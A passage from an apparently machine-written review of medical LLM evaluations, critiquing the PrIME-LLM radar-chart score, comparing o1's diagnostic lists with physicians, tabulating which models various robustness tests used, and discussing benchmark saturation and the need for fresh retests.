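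The researchers combine the five kinds of question into a score called PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's five accuracies on a radar chart and divide the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. With accuracies $a_1$ to $a_5$ in order around the chart, and $a_6 = a_1$, this works out as:

$$\text{PrIME-LLM} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} a_i a_{i+1}$$

They say this score reveals differences between models that ordinary accuracy hides, because it ranges from 0.64 to 0.78 while accuracy ranges only from 0.81 to 0.90. But a model with the same accuracy $a$ on all five kinds of question would score $a^2$, and squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. Most of the wider spread therefore comes from squaring. The two scores also rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

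Another 2026 study in *Science* does compare OpenAI's o1 with doctors on differential diagnosis. The model consistently outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, cautioned that the model was listing possible diagnoses as a second opinion, not making decisions during care.

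o1 was also one of the 21 models that Rao and colleagues tested. Its results in the two studies are compatible, since a model can often miss part of an answer key and still produce better lists than most doctors. But they make it hard to argue that weak scores on the teaching cases reveal a failure that physicians would avoid.

### Results from older models

Many of the experiments that found weaknesses tested either models that have since been replaced or small models chosen because researchers could run them on their own computers.

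| Test | Most capable models tested |
|---|---|
| "None of the other answers" in 68 questions | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| mARC-QA (familiar questions with unusual answers) | o1, DeepSeek-R1 |
| *CLExEval* (removing clues in stages) | GPT-4o-mini, HuatuoGPT-o1 |
| Evidence-use audit | Open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| HINDAUDIT (summaries written after discharge) | Qwen2.5, Phi-4 |
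| *MedEinst* (counterfactual pairs) | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 21-model study | GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4 |

The choice of model can matter more than the effects these studies measure. Nori and colleagues found that, with the same basic prompt, GPT-4o scored 49.3% on Microsoft's journal cases and the newer o3 scored 78.6%. MAI-DxO's later results came from even newer models. In the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, Сизов (2026) writes that the system did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models.

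Ordinary exam scores no longer show differences between models well. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 95.84% on MedQA, only 4.80 points above GPT-4o. On the reasoning questions of MedXpertQA, a harder exam, the reported gain was 26.33%. In *From Small to Large* (2026), published in November, the best MedQA score among 14 recent models was 94.7%, slightly below GPT-5's earlier score. When models are this close to the maximum, a stable or rising MedQA score is weak evidence that they have overcome their weaknesses on altered questions.

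Only a retest can settle whether current models do better, and the evidence so far is mixed. GPT-5-mini and GPT-6 Luna still chose "none" too rarely, though both are smaller models in their families. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better on a related test that invited them to abstain. Running the original 68 questions on current models, with and without that invitation, would show how much of the improvement comes from the models rather than from the invitation.

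*Medmarks* (2026), an open collection of medical benchmarks, makes retests easier by including all 100 mARC-QA questions, so researchers can give them to each new model under the same conditions. A higher score would still be ambiguous, because mARC-QA has been public since 2025 and newer models may have trained on it. A convincing retest would need new questions of the same kind and an ordinary version of each, to show whether the unusual detail causes the errors.

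Findings about data still apply when a more capable model is released. For example, the autism labels in the Q-CHAT-10 dataset will still come from applying a cut-off to a checklist score.
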